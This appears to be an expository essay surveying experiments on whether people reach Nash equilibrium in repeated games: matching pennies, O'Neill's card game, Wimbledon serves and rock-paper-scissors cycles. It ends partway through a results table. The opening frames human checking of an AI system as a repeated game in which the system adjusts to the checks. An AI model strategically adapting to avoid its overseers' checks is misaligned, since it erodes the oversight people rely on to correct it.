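# Do people converge to Nash equilibrium in repeated games? The laboratory evidence and what it implies for human oversight of AI

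## What does it mean for players to converge to a Nash equilibrium?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Its central concept, the Nash equilibrium, is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. John Nash worked out the idea in 1949 as a graduate student at Princeton. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the record of a seminar that marked his Nobel prize, lists applications that include auctions, insurance, voting, arms control and inspection. Anyone who uses the concept to predict behaviour assumes that people reach the equilibrium. Experimenters began to test that assumption in 1950, and for decades they have paid people to play the same games repeatedly and recorded what they do. A person who decides when to check an AI system's work,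 while the system adjusts to the checks, is also playing a repeated game, and equilibrium is the obvious first guess at how both will behave.

### Games, strategies and equilibrium

Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, described a game by its players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff function that gives every player a number for each combination of actions. A two-player game fits in a payoff table. One player (Row) picks a row, the other (Column) picks a column without knowing Row's choice, and the cell where they meet holds both payoffs. A best response is an action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do.

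A player can choose one action outright, which is a pure strategy, or choose among actions at random with fixed probabilities, which is a mixed strategy. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to everyone else's, though all the players might still do better if they changed strategies together. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. Some simple games have none in pure strategies. In two-person games where one player's gain is the other's loss, Nash equilibrium matches John von Neumann's earlier minimax solution, in which each player picks the strategy with the highest guaranteed average payoff.

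### Matching pennies with one payoff raised

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, gave students at the University of Virginia a version in which the winner earned 80 cents and the loser 40. They also ran a version that raised Row's payoff at Top-Left from 80 cents to 320 and changed nothing else. Here is the altered game, with Row's payoff first in each cell.

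| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 320, 40 | 40, 80 |
| **Bottom** | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

No cell of this table is an equilibrium. At Top-Left, Column would rather switch to Right. Row would then prefer Bottom, Column would then prefer Left, and Row would then prefer Top again. Any equilibrium must therefore be mixed, and we can find it with the indifference method. Nash showed that players in equilibrium put positive probability only on actions that do best against the others' strategies. If Row uses both Top and Bottom, the two must therefore give her the same average payoff, which constrains Column's probabilities. Likewise, Column's indifference constrains Row's probabilities.

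Let p be the probability that Row plays Top. Column then expects 40p + 80(1 − p) cents from Left and 80p + 40(1 − p) cents from Right. The two are equal when 80 − 40p = 40 + 40p, so p = 0.5.

Let q be the probability that Column plays Left. Row then expects 320q + 40(1 − q) cents from Top and 40q + 80(1 − q) cents from Bottom. The two are equal when 40 + 280q = 80 − 40q, so q = 40/320 = 0.125.

Row therefore mixes 50-50, and Column plays Left one time in eight. Row averages 75 cents a round and Column 60. If x replaces 320, the same algebra gives q = 40/x, so Column plays Left half the time in the ordinary game, where x is 80. Row's p does not depend on x.

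Quadrupling one of Row's payoffs changes only Column's equilibrium mix, which seems counterintuitive. If Column kept playing 50-50, Top would pay Row 180 cents on average and Bottom 60, so Row would always play Top. Column would then always play Right, and Row would do better with Bottom. Play settles only when Column chooses Left rarely enough that Row is indifferent between Top and Bottom, despite the 320 cents. Row's mix must also make Column indifferent between Left and Right, and it stays at 50-50 because Column's payoffs haven't changed. Goeree and Holt point out that the prediction for Row doesn't depend on attitudes to risk, because Column only ever faces two payoff levels. The 0.125 probability of Left does depend on them, because a Row player who dislikes gambling values the 320 cents less, and Column can then play Left somewhat more often. Yet the students who played as Row in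 their experiment overwhelmingly chose Top.

### What counts as getting there

Suppose two people play this game a hundred times. If the share of rounds in which Row plays Top approaches 0.5 and the share in which Column plays Left approaches 0.125, play has converged in frequencies. *Testing the TASP* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2009), an experiment with variants of rock-paper-scissors, distinguishes this from convergence in behaviour, a stricter standard under which players come to randomise with the equilibrium probabilities. Each round's choice should then look like an independent draw.

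Their example is the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Its average converges to one half, as a 50-50 mix requires, but anyone who has watched a few rounds can predict the next choice. If Row alternates between Top and Bottom this way in ordinary matching pennies, an observant Column wins every round and earns 80 cents each time, compared with an average of 60 in equilibrium. Row earns only 40 cents a round, despite playing Top and Bottom with exactly the equilibrium frequencies.

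Averaging over people can be as misleading as averaging over rounds. If half the Row players always choose Top and the other half always choose Bottom, the group average is 50-50 even though no individual plays that mix. Crawford (2001), in *Introduction to Experimental Game Theory*, observes that in experiments on zero-sum games with a mixed equilibrium, the whole group's choice frequencies come much closer to the prediction than individuals' frequencies do.

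Players may also converge in their beliefs about one another's play. John Harsanyi showed that one can read Row's 50-50 as Column's uncertainty about Row, who need not toss a coin. This reading helps because a player in a mixed equilibrium who is indifferent between two actions has no reason of her own to keep to the right proportions. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger proved that, with two players, if each knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational and knows what the other expects, then their expectations form a Nash equilibrium. In the laboratory, experimenters elicit beliefs by paying players for accurate forecasts of what their opponents will do. A player with accurate forecasts may still not choose the best response to them, so experimenters have to check beliefs and actions separately.

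Convergence is simpler in games with pure-strategy equilibria, where a group settles on one combination of actions and keeps playing it. Players who match the equilibrium frequencies almost always behave as the equilibrium predicts, because they don't have to randomize. But such games often have several equilibria, so it remains an open question which one a group will reach.

### Fictitious play

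Few people solve for indifference in their heads, so theorists have looked for simple rules that might lead players to equilibrium through experience. The oldest, which George Brown proposed in 1951, is fictitious play. The player counts how often the opponent has chosen each action, treats those proportions as the opponent's fixed mixed strategy, and plays a best response to it.

In the raised game, a Row player who follows this rule chooses Top as long as Left makes up more than an eighth of her tally, and Column chooses Right as long as Top makes up more than half of his. Suppose they have been playing Top-Right for a while. Once the share of Left in Row's tally falls below an eighth, she switches to Bottom. Column keeps playing Right until Top falls below half of his tally, then switches to Left. Row goes back to Top once Left rises above an eighth of hers. The overall frequencies approach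 0.5 for Top and 0.125 for Left, but the choices come in long, predictable runs. Cason and colleagues note that whenever fictitious play converges to a mixed equilibrium, it does so only in frequencies. In some games it cycles without converging.

With some randomness added to the rule, behaviour can converge in the long run. But if players give more weight to recent rounds, as people in experiments seem to, their choices always depend somewhat on earlier ones. When choices late in a session still show this dependence, Cason and colleagues see three possible explanations: play is diverging, it will only ever get close to equilibrium, or it would converge if the session went on.

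### How a laboratory study works

Experimenters recruit subjects, usually students, explain the rules and pay them in cash according to what they earn in the game. Goeree and Holt recruited groups of ten undergraduates from economics classes and paid them $6 for arriving on time plus their winnings. The students took home between $15 and $60 for two hours. Cason and colleagues varied the stakes, paying some subjects two and a half times as much per point as others, because some theories predict that higher payoffs change how people play.

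The number of rounds varies widely between experiments. Goeree and Holt had subjects play each game once, to see what people do without practice in that game, while in one study that Crawford reviews, each subject played the same zero-sum game for 60 rounds. The feedback after each round also varies. Subjects may learn the opponent's choice or only some summary of it, and a player who never sees what an opponent did cannot keep the tally that fictitious play requires.

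How an experiment matches its players is often the design choice with the largest consequences. Subjects either play every round with the same partner or meet a new partner each round under random rematching. Crawford describes an experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil that ran a game both ways with the same payoff table. Two players each chose one of seven effort levels, and their payoffs depended on their own effort and on the lower of the two. Any common level was an equilibrium, and the highest was best for both. Of the 14 fixed pairs, 12 had reached the highest minimum effort within seven rounds, many of them after starting much lower. Under random rematching, in runs of three or five rounds, efforts stayed scattered around an average between 4 and 5 and showed no trend. Crawford's explanation is that people in fixed pairs knew they could influence what their partner did next, while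 people who were rematched treated that influence as negligible.

### Why a fixed partner adds equilibria

In 1950 the RAND mathematicians Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood had two people play a game a hundred times. Each player earned more by defecting, whatever the other did, but both earned more if they both cooperated than if they both defected. The pair cooperated a fair amount. In a note that Goeree and Holt reprint, Nash objected that the subjects were really playing "one large multi-move game".

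Cooperation can be an equilibrium of a repeated game even when it is not an equilibrium of the stage game, the single game that the pair repeats. Suppose that both players earn 3 a round if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and that a lone defector earns 5 while the partner earns 0. Mutual defection is then the only equilibrium of the stage game. Now suppose that after each round there is a probability d of another, and that both players follow the rule "cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever". A player who keeps to the rule earns an expected total of 3/(1 − d). A player who defects earns 5 now and 1 in every later round, an expected total of 5 + d/(1 − d). Keeping to the rule is at least as good whenever d is 0.5 or more, so cooperation throughout is an equilibrium of the repeated game. More generally, the folk theorem says that if players are patient and the game is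 likely enough to go on, they can sustain in equilibrium any feasible average payoffs that give each of them more than the worst the others could force on them. In this example, cooperation is no longer an equilibrium if the players know which round is the last. Both defect in that round because no punishment can follow it, so the threat of punishment has no effect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

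With fixed partners, then, players can miss the equilibrium of the stage game and still be in an equilibrium of the repeated game. But equilibrium in the repeated game rules out very little. Crawford remarks of the effort experiment that it is consistent with any pattern of play over time, so it fits the results without explaining them. Zero-sum games avoid this problem, as Nash also recognised in his note. When one player's gain is the other's loss, the players have nothing to cooperate about, and one can treat the rounds as separate games.

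### Two arguments for expecting equilibrium

In his 1950 doctoral thesis, Nash gave two reasons to expect equilibrium, neither of which, according to Kuhn and colleagues, appeared in anything else he published. One reason concerns rational players who know the game and play it once. If a theory makes a unique prediction of their behaviour, and the players can work it out for themselves, the prediction can be correct only if it gives none of them a reason to depart from it. Only an equilibrium meets that condition. Nash called this reading "rationalistic and idealizing". It requires players to know the payoffs and be able to find the solution, and the solution must be unique, which it is not in the effort game. In *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, a review of how learning programs behave in games, Hartline (2026) notes that under standard assumptions no algorithm finds an equilibrium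 in every two-player game in reasonable time, and concludes that people cannot either. However, that result concerns the hardest cases among large games, and matching pennies took only two lines of algebra to solve.

The other argument, which Nash called the mass-action interpretation, does not require players to reason this way. It supposes a large population for each role in the game, with players drawn at random to play one another repeatedly. They need not know the payoff table, but they learn from experience which actions earn more and drop those that do worse. Nash argued that if the share of each population using each action is stable, then every action still in use must earn at least as much as any alternative, and the shares form an equilibrium.

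Jörgen Weibull showed at the Nobel seminar that, for a broad class of adjustment rules, if a population starts with every action in use and settles down, it settles at a Nash equilibrium. This result does not show that the population will settle down. Hartline explains that simple learning rules reliably lead to a weaker outcome called a correlated equilibrium, in which each action is a best response given what it reveals about the others' choices, but the players' choices need not be independent of each other.

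The two arguments have to be tested with different experiments. Games that people play once test the argument from reasoning, and many rounds with random rematching come close to the populations Nash described. Fixed pairs fit neither argument well, since partners can learn each other's habits and try to change them. What counts as convergence also depends on the argument. In the room where half the Row players always choose Top and the other half always choose Bottom, nobody randomises. But on the population reading, the Row players together are playing the equilibrium mix, because a Column player who meets a stranger each round faces a 50-50 chance of Top or Bottom. If the same people played in fixed pairs, each Column player would soon learn which one their partner always chooses.

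## Do people play a mixed equilibrium when it is the only one?

A zero-sum game whose only equilibrium is mixed is a strong test of the theory, because players can't settle on cooperation or a second equilibrium instead. Experimenters had tried such games on students for decades, mostly finding that the equilibrium predicted play poorly, before Barry O'Neill designed one that avoided weaknesses he had found in the earlier tests. Later experimenters have often reused his game.

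### O'Neill's card game

*Nonmetric test of the minimax theory of two-person zerosum games* (O'Neill, 1987) reports an experiment in which two players each hold four cards: a Joker, an Ace, a Two and a Three. Both players show one card at the same time. Player 1 wins if they show two Jokers or two different number cards, counting the Ace as a number. Otherwise, Player 2 wins. The table gives the winner for each pair of cards, with Player 1 choosing the row.

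| | Joker | Ace | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Joker** | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 2 | Player 2 |
| **Ace** | Player 2 | Player 2 | Player 1 | Player 1 |
| **Two** | Player 2 | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1 |
| **Three** | Player 2 | Player 1 | Player 1 | Player 2 |

Let j be the probability that Player 2 shows the Joker, and suppose Player 2 shows each of the three number cards equally often. Player 1's Joker wins with probability j. A number card wins when Player 2 shows one of the other two numbers, which happens with probability 2(1 − j)/3. These probabilities are equal when 3j = 2 − 2j, so j = 0.4. The same calculation with the players' roles switched also gives 0.4. In equilibrium, each player shows the Joker 40% of the time and each number card 20% of the time, and Player 1 wins 40% of the rounds.

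Attitudes to risk don't affect this solution, unlike that of the raised matching pennies game, because a round can only end in a win or a loss. Playing a fixed partner doesn't add equilibria either. Walker and Wooders note in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001) that the repeated game also has only one equilibrium, in which each player draws independently from the same mix in every round.

O'Neill had 25 pairs play 105 rounds each, always against the same opponent, with a nickel for the winner of each round. That makes 5,250 decisions. Hirasawa, Kandori and Matsushita (2022), in *Using Big Data and Machine Learning to Uncover How Players Choose Mixed Strategies*, reprint the totals:

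| | Joker | Ace | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Player 1s | 36.2% | 22.1% | 21.5% | 20.3% |
| Player 2s | 42.6% | 22.6% | 17.9% | 16.9% |

Player 1s won about 41% of the rounds. O'Neill concluded that the average frequencies and the shares of wins were almost exactly what minimax predicts, though he found that subjects differed from one another more than it predicts.

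The win rate is weaker evidence of equilibrium play than the card frequencies. If both players picked all four cards equally often, Player 1 would still win 7/16 of the time, or about 44%, which is near the predicted share. Against an opponent who plays the equilibrium mix, every card wins equally often, so a player can choose cards in any way and still finish near that share. But both groups showed the Joker far more than a quarter of the time, which is the rate that equal picking would produce.

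### The same decisions, player by player

A player who draws independently from the equilibrium mix will show about 42 Jokers in 105 rounds, and more than 95% of such players will show between 32 and 52. O'Neill's 50 subjects showed between 17 and 76, and 14 of them fell outside the 32 to 52 range. Their deviations from equilibrium largely cancelled out in the average.

The chi-square test compares a player's counts with the expected counts for all the cards at once. For each card, it squares the difference between the two counts and divides by the expected count, then adds up the results. The test rejects equilibrium play if the sum exceeds a threshold that only 5% of true equilibrium players would exceed. About one equilibrium player in 20 therefore fails by chance, so a group's results are evidence against equilibrium play only if many more than that fail.

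A second test compares how often each action wins. In equilibrium, every action in use must win equally often. If a player wins more often with the Joker than with the number cards, the opponent has the mix wrong and the player is failing to take advantage of it. In one of O'Neill's pairs, Player 2 showed the Joker in 72% of rounds. Player 1 won 83% of the time with the Joker and 21% with the number cards, yet showed the Joker in only a third of the rounds. Player 1 still won 42% of the rounds, very close to the equilibrium share, although neither player was near the equilibrium mix. When Walker and Wooders applied this test to all 50 subjects, it rejected equal win rates for 10 of them, where chance would account for two or three.

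The third test checks the order of a player's choices by counting runs. A run is an unbroken string of the same choice, so Left, Left, Right, Left contains three runs. A player who shows 42 Jokers in 105 independent rounds will produce about 51 runs if the other cards are counted as one choice. A player with many more runs than that switches too often, and one with many fewer repeats too often. This test rejected independence for 15 of O'Neill's 50 subjects, 13 of whom switched too often.

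Before Walker and Wooders, Brown and Rosenthal (1990) had reanalysed O'Neill's 5,250 decisions in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis* and found much less support for minimax than he had. Choices depended strongly on earlier choices, and for several players they depended on what the opponent had recently done. Brown and Rosenthal infer from the second finding that the players did not believe their opponents were following minimax, since someone who thought an opponent was drawing at random would have no reason to look at the opponent's last few cards. Players did not get closer to minimax behaviour as they gained experience.

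O'Neill's subjects came close to convergence in frequencies as a group, but many of them did not as individuals. The subjects also failed to converge in behaviour.

### Not aiming at the mix, or missing it

Players in O'Neill's game may miss the minimax share of 40% Jokers because they aren't aiming for it, or because they are aiming for it but randomise badly. To separate possible causes, Shachat (2002), in *Mixed strategy play and the minimax hypothesis*, had players state the mixtures they wanted to play. Their choices still did not match minimax, so poor randomising can't be the whole explanation.

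*Does Minimax Work?* (Binmore, Swierzbinski and Proulx, 2001) was more favourable, reporting experimental support for minimax in zero-sum games. Part of the disagreement is probably about the standard for judging support. *Minimax Play by Teams* (Okano, 2008) lists the same experiment among those in which choice frequencies varied more from player to player than the theory allows.

The results also depend heavily on which game the experimenter picks. In a 2016 study, experimenters at Harvard, the Technion and the University of Pittsburgh removed that choice by drawing their games at random. Each game had two players with two actions each, and a random number for each cell set the row player's chance of winning a few cents. The experimenters kept the first ten games whose only equilibrium was mixed. Each participant played one game for 500 rounds against the same anonymous opponent.

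Among the 90 pairs who knew the payoffs, a chi-square test rejected minimax for every pair. Play was close to equilibrium in games where equilibrium was close to 50-50, and further from it in games where equilibrium was further from 50-50. In the most lopsided game, Row should choose the first action 98.5% of the time and Column 20.6%. Over the first hundred rounds, Row players chose it 79.8% of the time and Column players 63.3%, so Column players favored the action they should have chosen less often. Across the ten games, each extra unit of distance between the equilibrium and 50-50 added about 0.85 units to the distance between the equilibrium and actual play. It would have added 1 unit if everyone had played 50-50 in every game. The pattern was the same for another 90 pairs who never learned the payoffs or saw their opponents' choices.

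Some of the reported agreement between play and equilibrium may therefore come from experimenters choosing games in which the equilibrium resembles what people would do anyway. Play also did not settle at the equilibrium in Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura's comparison of twelve games.

### Tennis serves

Walker and Wooders argue that students in a laboratory, with an hour or two to learn a game and nickels at stake, have too little time and incentive to learn to play well. A newcomer can learn the rules of poker in a few minutes but will still lose to people who have played for years. So they studied professional tennis players, who have devoted their lives to a game that rewards unpredictability.

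Their model treats each point as a two-by-two game in which the server aims to the receiver's left or right and the receiver guesses a side. In their illustrative example, a serve to the left wins the point 58% of the time if the receiver guesses left and 79% if the receiver guesses right. A serve to the right wins 73% and 49% of the time, respectively. In equilibrium, the receiver guesses left two times in three, the server serves left 53% of the time, and the server wins 65% of points in either direction.

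The equal-win-rate test can be applied to tennis serves even though a videotape doesn't show the receiver's guess or the true probabilities needed to calculate the equilibrium mix. Walker and Wooders coded about 3,000 first serves from ten matches between top men, mostly finals, and divided them into 40 sets by match, server and side of the court. The test rejected equal win rates in one of the 40 sets, where two rejections would be expected by chance. The runs test rejected independence in five, and the serves taken together showed too much switching. The tennis players therefore passed the win-rate test, which O'Neill's students had failed, and came closer than the students to passing the test of independence.

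This evidence is less decisive for two reasons. Long matches supply more points, but a match may be long because both players are close to equilibrium. The test can also miss errors. In Walker and Wooders' simulation, if every receiver in their example guessed left half the time instead of two thirds, the test on all 40 sets would have only a 58% chance of detecting it.

Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2016), in *Nash at Wimbledon*, addressed the second problem with nearly 500,000 serves from more than 3,000 matches, recorded by the Hawk-Eye ball-tracking system. They also used a more powerful test. Men's win rates still fitted minimax. Women's fitted less closely, though far better than those of O'Neill's subjects. Both men and women changed serve direction too often.

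In tennis, higher-ranked men had a weaker tendency to switch too often than lower-ranked men. In women's matches, servers won equally often in both directions when the receiver was above the median rank, but clearly did not when she was below it. This follows from the theory, because the receiver's guessing makes the server's two directions equally good. Gauriot and colleagues suspect that men and women differ because the serve matters more in men's tennis. Men serve faster and win 64% of points on their own serve, against 58% for women, so being predictable would hurt a male player more and make him less likely to reach the top.

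### Professionals in the laboratory

People who learn to randomise through experience might carry the skill over to an unfamiliar game. In *Experientia Docet* (2008), Palacios-Huerta and Volij brought professional soccer players into a laboratory to play two games for money, O'Neill's card game and a two-by-two game modelled on penalty kicks. They report that none of the players had seen O'Neill's game before, but that the professionals played both games close to equilibrium and college students did not.

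One of two replies, Wooders's *Does Experience Teach?* (2010), reanalysed the data and objected partly that many of the professionals' frequencies were too close to the equilibrium. If eighty people each tossed a coin 100 times, chance would scatter their results much more widely than 49 to 51 heads. Wooders split the session in half and found that professionals who had overplayed a card in the first half tended to underplay it in the second. This helped bring their totals close to the equilibrium, but in each half taken separately, more players missed the equilibrium mix than chance would explain. They seem to have kept count and made corrections, which can produce the right frequencies without playing randomly.

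Levitt, List and Reiley (2009), in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, repeated the experiment with different people: college students, professional bridge players, world-class poker players and professional soccer players from the United States. They found little evidence that real-world experience carried over to these games.

The soccer result failed a replication and has problems in its own data, so it is weak evidence. These objections don't apply to the tennis findings, which concern people playing their own game. Poker players are an intermediate case. In a laboratory game that resembled poker, experts bet too often, as students did, but they came closer to equilibrium than the students and called bets at the equilibrium rate. Skill may well transfer when the new game resembles the old one, but O'Neill's card game resembles neither poker nor a penalty kick.

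### Two heads

Ordinary students also do better when they play in pairs. Okano had students at the University of Tokyo play O'Neill's game either alone or in teams of two. Teammates discussed every choice, and each team played against another team. Each student earned the same for a win in both conditions. Okano replaced the cards with colours because earlier subjects had favoured the Ace too much, and analysed 132 rounds from 18 pairs of opponents in each condition.

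| Players failing each test at the 5% level (about 2 expected by chance) | Teams (of 36) | Individuals (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies of the four actions | 3 | 8 |
| Equal win rates | 3 | 8 |
| Independence (runs) | 5 | 3 |

The teams did about as well as true equilibrium players would on the first two tests, but slightly worse than the individuals on the test of independence.

Okano traced the individuals' trouble partly to Player 2s repeating a losing choice. When both players showed the Joker, which is a loss for Player 2, the same outcome tended to come up again in the next round. Teams showed no such pattern, and Okano's explanation is that two people talking are more likely to notice a repeated mistake than one person alone.

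Okano (2014), in *Reexamination of Teams Play in Mixed-Strategy Game Experiment*, then applied Wooders' checks to the teams. Their frequencies varied about as much as chance predicts, and a team's play in the first half was unrelated to its play in the second. For individuals, the Joker frequencies in the two halves had a rank correlation of 0.71. People who played too many Jokers early on kept doing so, which fits Brown and Rosenthal's finding that experience didn't help.

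Teams did less well in a harder game. Okano (2017), in *Team vs. Individual, Hypothesis Testing vs. Model Selection, and the Minimax Model*, used a game with five actions per player and equilibrium probabilities of 3/8, 2/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/8. Over 120 rounds, the teams' choice frequencies were consistent with minimax in the first half but drifted away from it in the second. Individuals' frequencies departed from it in both halves. Even in the first half, the teams may not have been playing the equilibrium, because a model in which players learn from their opponents' past choices fitted those rounds better than minimax did. For individuals, minimax fitted the pooled choices better than any of the learning models he tried, although statistical tests had rejected it.

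### Why people switch too often, and what it costs them

Psychologists studied how people produce random sequences long before economists did. Okano summarises their finding that human sequences contain too few long runs and too many alternations, and balance the events too evenly over short stretches. People seem to want every short stretch to look like the whole sequence, but in a random sequence many don't. Someone who shows the Joker with 40% probability in each round, independently of earlier rounds, will usually go seven or eight rounds without one at some point in 105 rounds, but a person trying to look random would rarely let that happen.

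Not all players switch too often. In Okano's own experiment, nearly all the individuals and teams who failed the runs test had repeated themselves too much. He cites a suggestion that anonymous play through a computer encourages repetition, while turning over cards face to face, as O'Neill's subjects did, encourages switching.

An opponent can exploit either habit. If a player of ordinary matching pennies changes sides in 60% of rounds instead of 50%, an opponent who always bets on a change will win 60% of the time. At Goeree and Holt's stakes of 80 cents and 40, the opponent then earns an average of 64 cents a round instead of 60. The gain is hard to notice, because over 100 rounds luck alone can easily move a win rate ten percentage points in either direction. And against a computer that draws from the equilibrium mix, switching too often doesn't lower a player's expected earnings. A student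 may therefore play for an hour without any clear sign that something is wrong.

Hirasawa and colleagues measured how much a well-informed opponent could gain. Their data came from Kandori's online game theory course, which asks students to find a partner and play 30 rounds of O'Neill's game with a King in place of the Joker. The students were unsupervised and unpaid, and 2,577 pairs remained after the researchers dropped a few suspicious records. The averages were much like O'Neill's. Player 1s showed the King 34.8% of the time and won 41.9% of the rounds. But players avoided repeating a number card. Player 1s showed the Three in 19.9% of rounds overall, but in only 14.8% of rounds right after they had shown it.

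The researchers trained a neural network on 80% of the pairs and used it to predict the other pairs' choices from the history of play. A Player 2 who chose the best reply to the network's forecast in any one round would lose 30.9% of the time instead of 41.9%. Much of this gain comes from Player 1s showing too few Kings. A Player 2 who always showed the King would lose only when Player 1 did the same, or about 35% of the time. Patterns in the sequence of play account for roughly the other four points. Both figures are based on Player 1 carrying on as before, but a real Player 1 would presumably notice an opponent who showed nothing but Kings.

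When the researchers cut the sample to the size of an ordinary laboratory experiment, the network predicted little better than simpler models did. A single opponent who sees only 30 or 100 rounds has far less data than that. But many people share these habits, so an opponent can learn them from thousands of strangers and use them against someone new in the first few rounds.

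## Does play settle down or go round in cycles, and does the pace of the game matter?

O'Neill's players reacted to their opponents' last few cards. When everyone reacts to everyone else's recent choices, play can cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, if a crowd plays Rock too often, Paper becomes the best choice. As people switch to Paper, Scissors becomes best, and as they switch to Scissors, Rock becomes best again. Learning theory predicts that these cycles die out in some games and persist in others, even when the games have the same equilibrium.

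### Why some loops shrink and others grow

Best-response dynamics describes how play changes in a large population whose members all play the same game against one another. Let x be the population's average mix of Rock, Paper and Scissors, and let b(x) be the action that is the best response to x. At every moment, x moves straight toward b(x), and its rate of change is b(x) − x. The rule is a continuous-time counterpart of fictitious play.

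Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2012), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, designed two games, and this rule behaves differently in each. The table shows a player's payoff for each choice against each of the opponent's choices.

| | Stable: vs Rock | vs Paper | vs Scissors | Unstable: vs Rock | vs Paper | vs Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 36 | 24 | 66 | 60 | 0 | 66 |
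| **Paper** | 96 | 36 | 30 | 72 | 60 | 30 |
| **Scissors** | 24 | 96 | 36 | 0 | 72 | 60 |

Both games have the same unique equilibrium, in which players choose Rock and Paper a quarter of the time each and Scissors half the time. Against that mix, every action earns 48 on average in either game. In the unstable game, for example, Paper earns 0.25 × 72 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.5 × 30 = 48.

The games differ in how good a draw is. In the unstable game a draw pays 60, which is nearly as much as a win and far more than a loss. In the stable game a draw pays 36, which is much less than a win and only a little more than a loss. Suppose a population has been playing mostly Paper and is now moving towards Scissors, with nobody playing Rock. In the stable game, Rock becomes the best response once 71% of the population plays Scissors. In the unstable game this happens only at 92%, because Scissors players earn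 so much from drawing with each other. The population therefore overshoots much further towards Scissors before it turns, and then does the same towards Rock.

Andrea Gaunersdorfer and Josef Hofbauer gave an exact test of stability in 1995. The test measures each win and loss as a distance from the payoff for a draw. The equilibrium is unstable if the product of the three losses is larger than the product of the three wins. The unstable game has wins of 12, 12 and 6 and losses of 60, 60 and 30. The stable game has wins of 60, 60 and 30 and losses of 12, 12 and 6.

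Under best-response dynamics, play in the stable game spirals in to the equilibrium from any starting point. In the unstable game, play settles into a fixed loop, which Cason and colleagues calculated to be a triangle with corners at 69% Rock, 78% Paper and 89% Scissors. Theorists call such a loop a Shapley polygon, after Lloyd Shapley, who in 1964 published the first game in which fictitious play never converges.

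Shapley's players gave every past round equal weight, so each new round moved their tallies less than the last. The loops therefore took longer each time, and even the average of play never settled. Michel Benaïm, Hofbauer and Ed Hopkins showed in 2009 that if players give more weight to recent rounds, play still goes round the polygon forever, but its average over time converges to a point called the time average of the Shapley polygon, or TASP. In the unstable game, the TASP is about 0.24 Rock, 0.31 Paper and 0.45 Scissors. Players going round the loop earn 51.1 on average, compared with 48 in equilibrium, because they spend much of their time near the corners, where draws are common.

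People make errors, which weakens the prediction. If players choose better actions more often but not always, play in the unstable game cycles only when their choices follow payoffs closely enough. Otherwise, it settles near an even mix. Play in the stable game should settle however closely choices follow payoffs.

### Rock-paper-scissors as a video game

To see whether people go round these loops, Cason and colleagues put students at Purdue and the University of California, Santa Cruz, in groups of eight. Each student played against the average mix of the whole group. Players chose a mixture by clicking a point in a triangle on the screen, with the three pure actions at its corners. A heat map on the triangle showed how much each mixture would earn against the group's current mix, so players didn't have to calculate it. In debriefings, most described the task as an enjoyable and not very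 challenging video game.

Each period lasted 180 seconds, and each of the 11 sessions had 25 paid periods, in five blocks of five. Between blocks the experimenters changed the game and the way players could move:

- **Continuous instant:** a player could click at any time, and the mixture jumped there at once.
- **Continuous slow:** a player could click at any time, but the mixture drifted towards the click, taking 10 seconds to travel from one corner to another.
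- **Discrete mixed:** the period had 20 rounds of nine seconds, and players chose any mixture for each round.
- **Discrete pure:** the same 20 rounds, but players had to choose Rock, Paper or Scissors outright.

The researchers counted cycles by drawing a line from the equilibrium to the edge of the triangle and recording each time the group's average crossed it. The next table gives the average number of crossings per period, with those in the predicted direction before the slash and those in the opposite direction after it. It also gives the average squared distance of the group's mix from equilibrium, which is 0.181 for the Shapley triangle.

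| Condition | Stable: crossings | Stable: distance | Unstable: crossings | Unstable: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous instant | 24.1 / 5.8 | 0.039 | 30.3 / 1.9 | 0.112 |
| Continuous slow | 9.3 / 0.9 | 0.014 | 8.3 / 0.0 | 0.044 |
| Discrete mixed | 2.1 / 1.3 | 0.048 | 1.8 / 0.3 | 0.089 |
| Discrete pure | 0.5 / 0.7 | 0.093 | 0.9 / 0.2 | 0.129 |

Cycles appeared in both continuous conditions, in both games. They were wider in the unstable game, as theory predicts, though always narrower than the Shapley triangle. In the stable game they should have died away, but they did not. They shrank from the first period of a block to the last in nearly every case, but then levelled off with the group still about 0.1 from equilibrium.

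One possible reason is that the theory describes an infinitely large population. In a group of eight, one player's stray click moves the average, and the others' responses can start a new cycle before the last one has died out.

Small groups also make the distance figures for the discrete pure condition harder to interpret. If eight players each drew independently from the equilibrium mix, the group's average squared distance from equilibrium would be about 0.078 by chance alone. The stable game's 0.093 is not far above that, and its crossings show no consistent direction, so most of that distance is probably sampling noise.

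The experimenters also ran a mirror image of the unstable game, in which Rock beats Paper, Paper beats Scissors and Scissors beats Rock, but only in the continuous slow condition. The equilibrium is the same, but the best-response cycle runs in the opposite direction. Players' choices reversed direction too, with 8.5 crossings per period in the new direction and 0.3 in the old one. Noise would not be expected to reverse direction when the payoffs do, so this is the clearest evidence in the experiment that players were following best responses.

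### What the averages look like

Over a whole period, the cycles mostly cancel out, and the averages land near equilibrium.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 48 |
| TASP, unstable game | 0.242 | 0.31 | 0.449 | 51.1 |
| Stable, continuous instant | 0.226 | 0.269 | 0.504 | 47.59 |
| Stable, continuous slow | 0.236 | 0.265 | 0.500 | 48.03 |
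| Stable, discrete mixed | 0.242 | 0.294 | 0.464 | 47.95 |
| Stable, discrete pure | 0.247 | 0.320 | 0.433 | 47.57 |
| Unstable, continuous instant | 0.247 | 0.318 | 0.435 | 49.82 |
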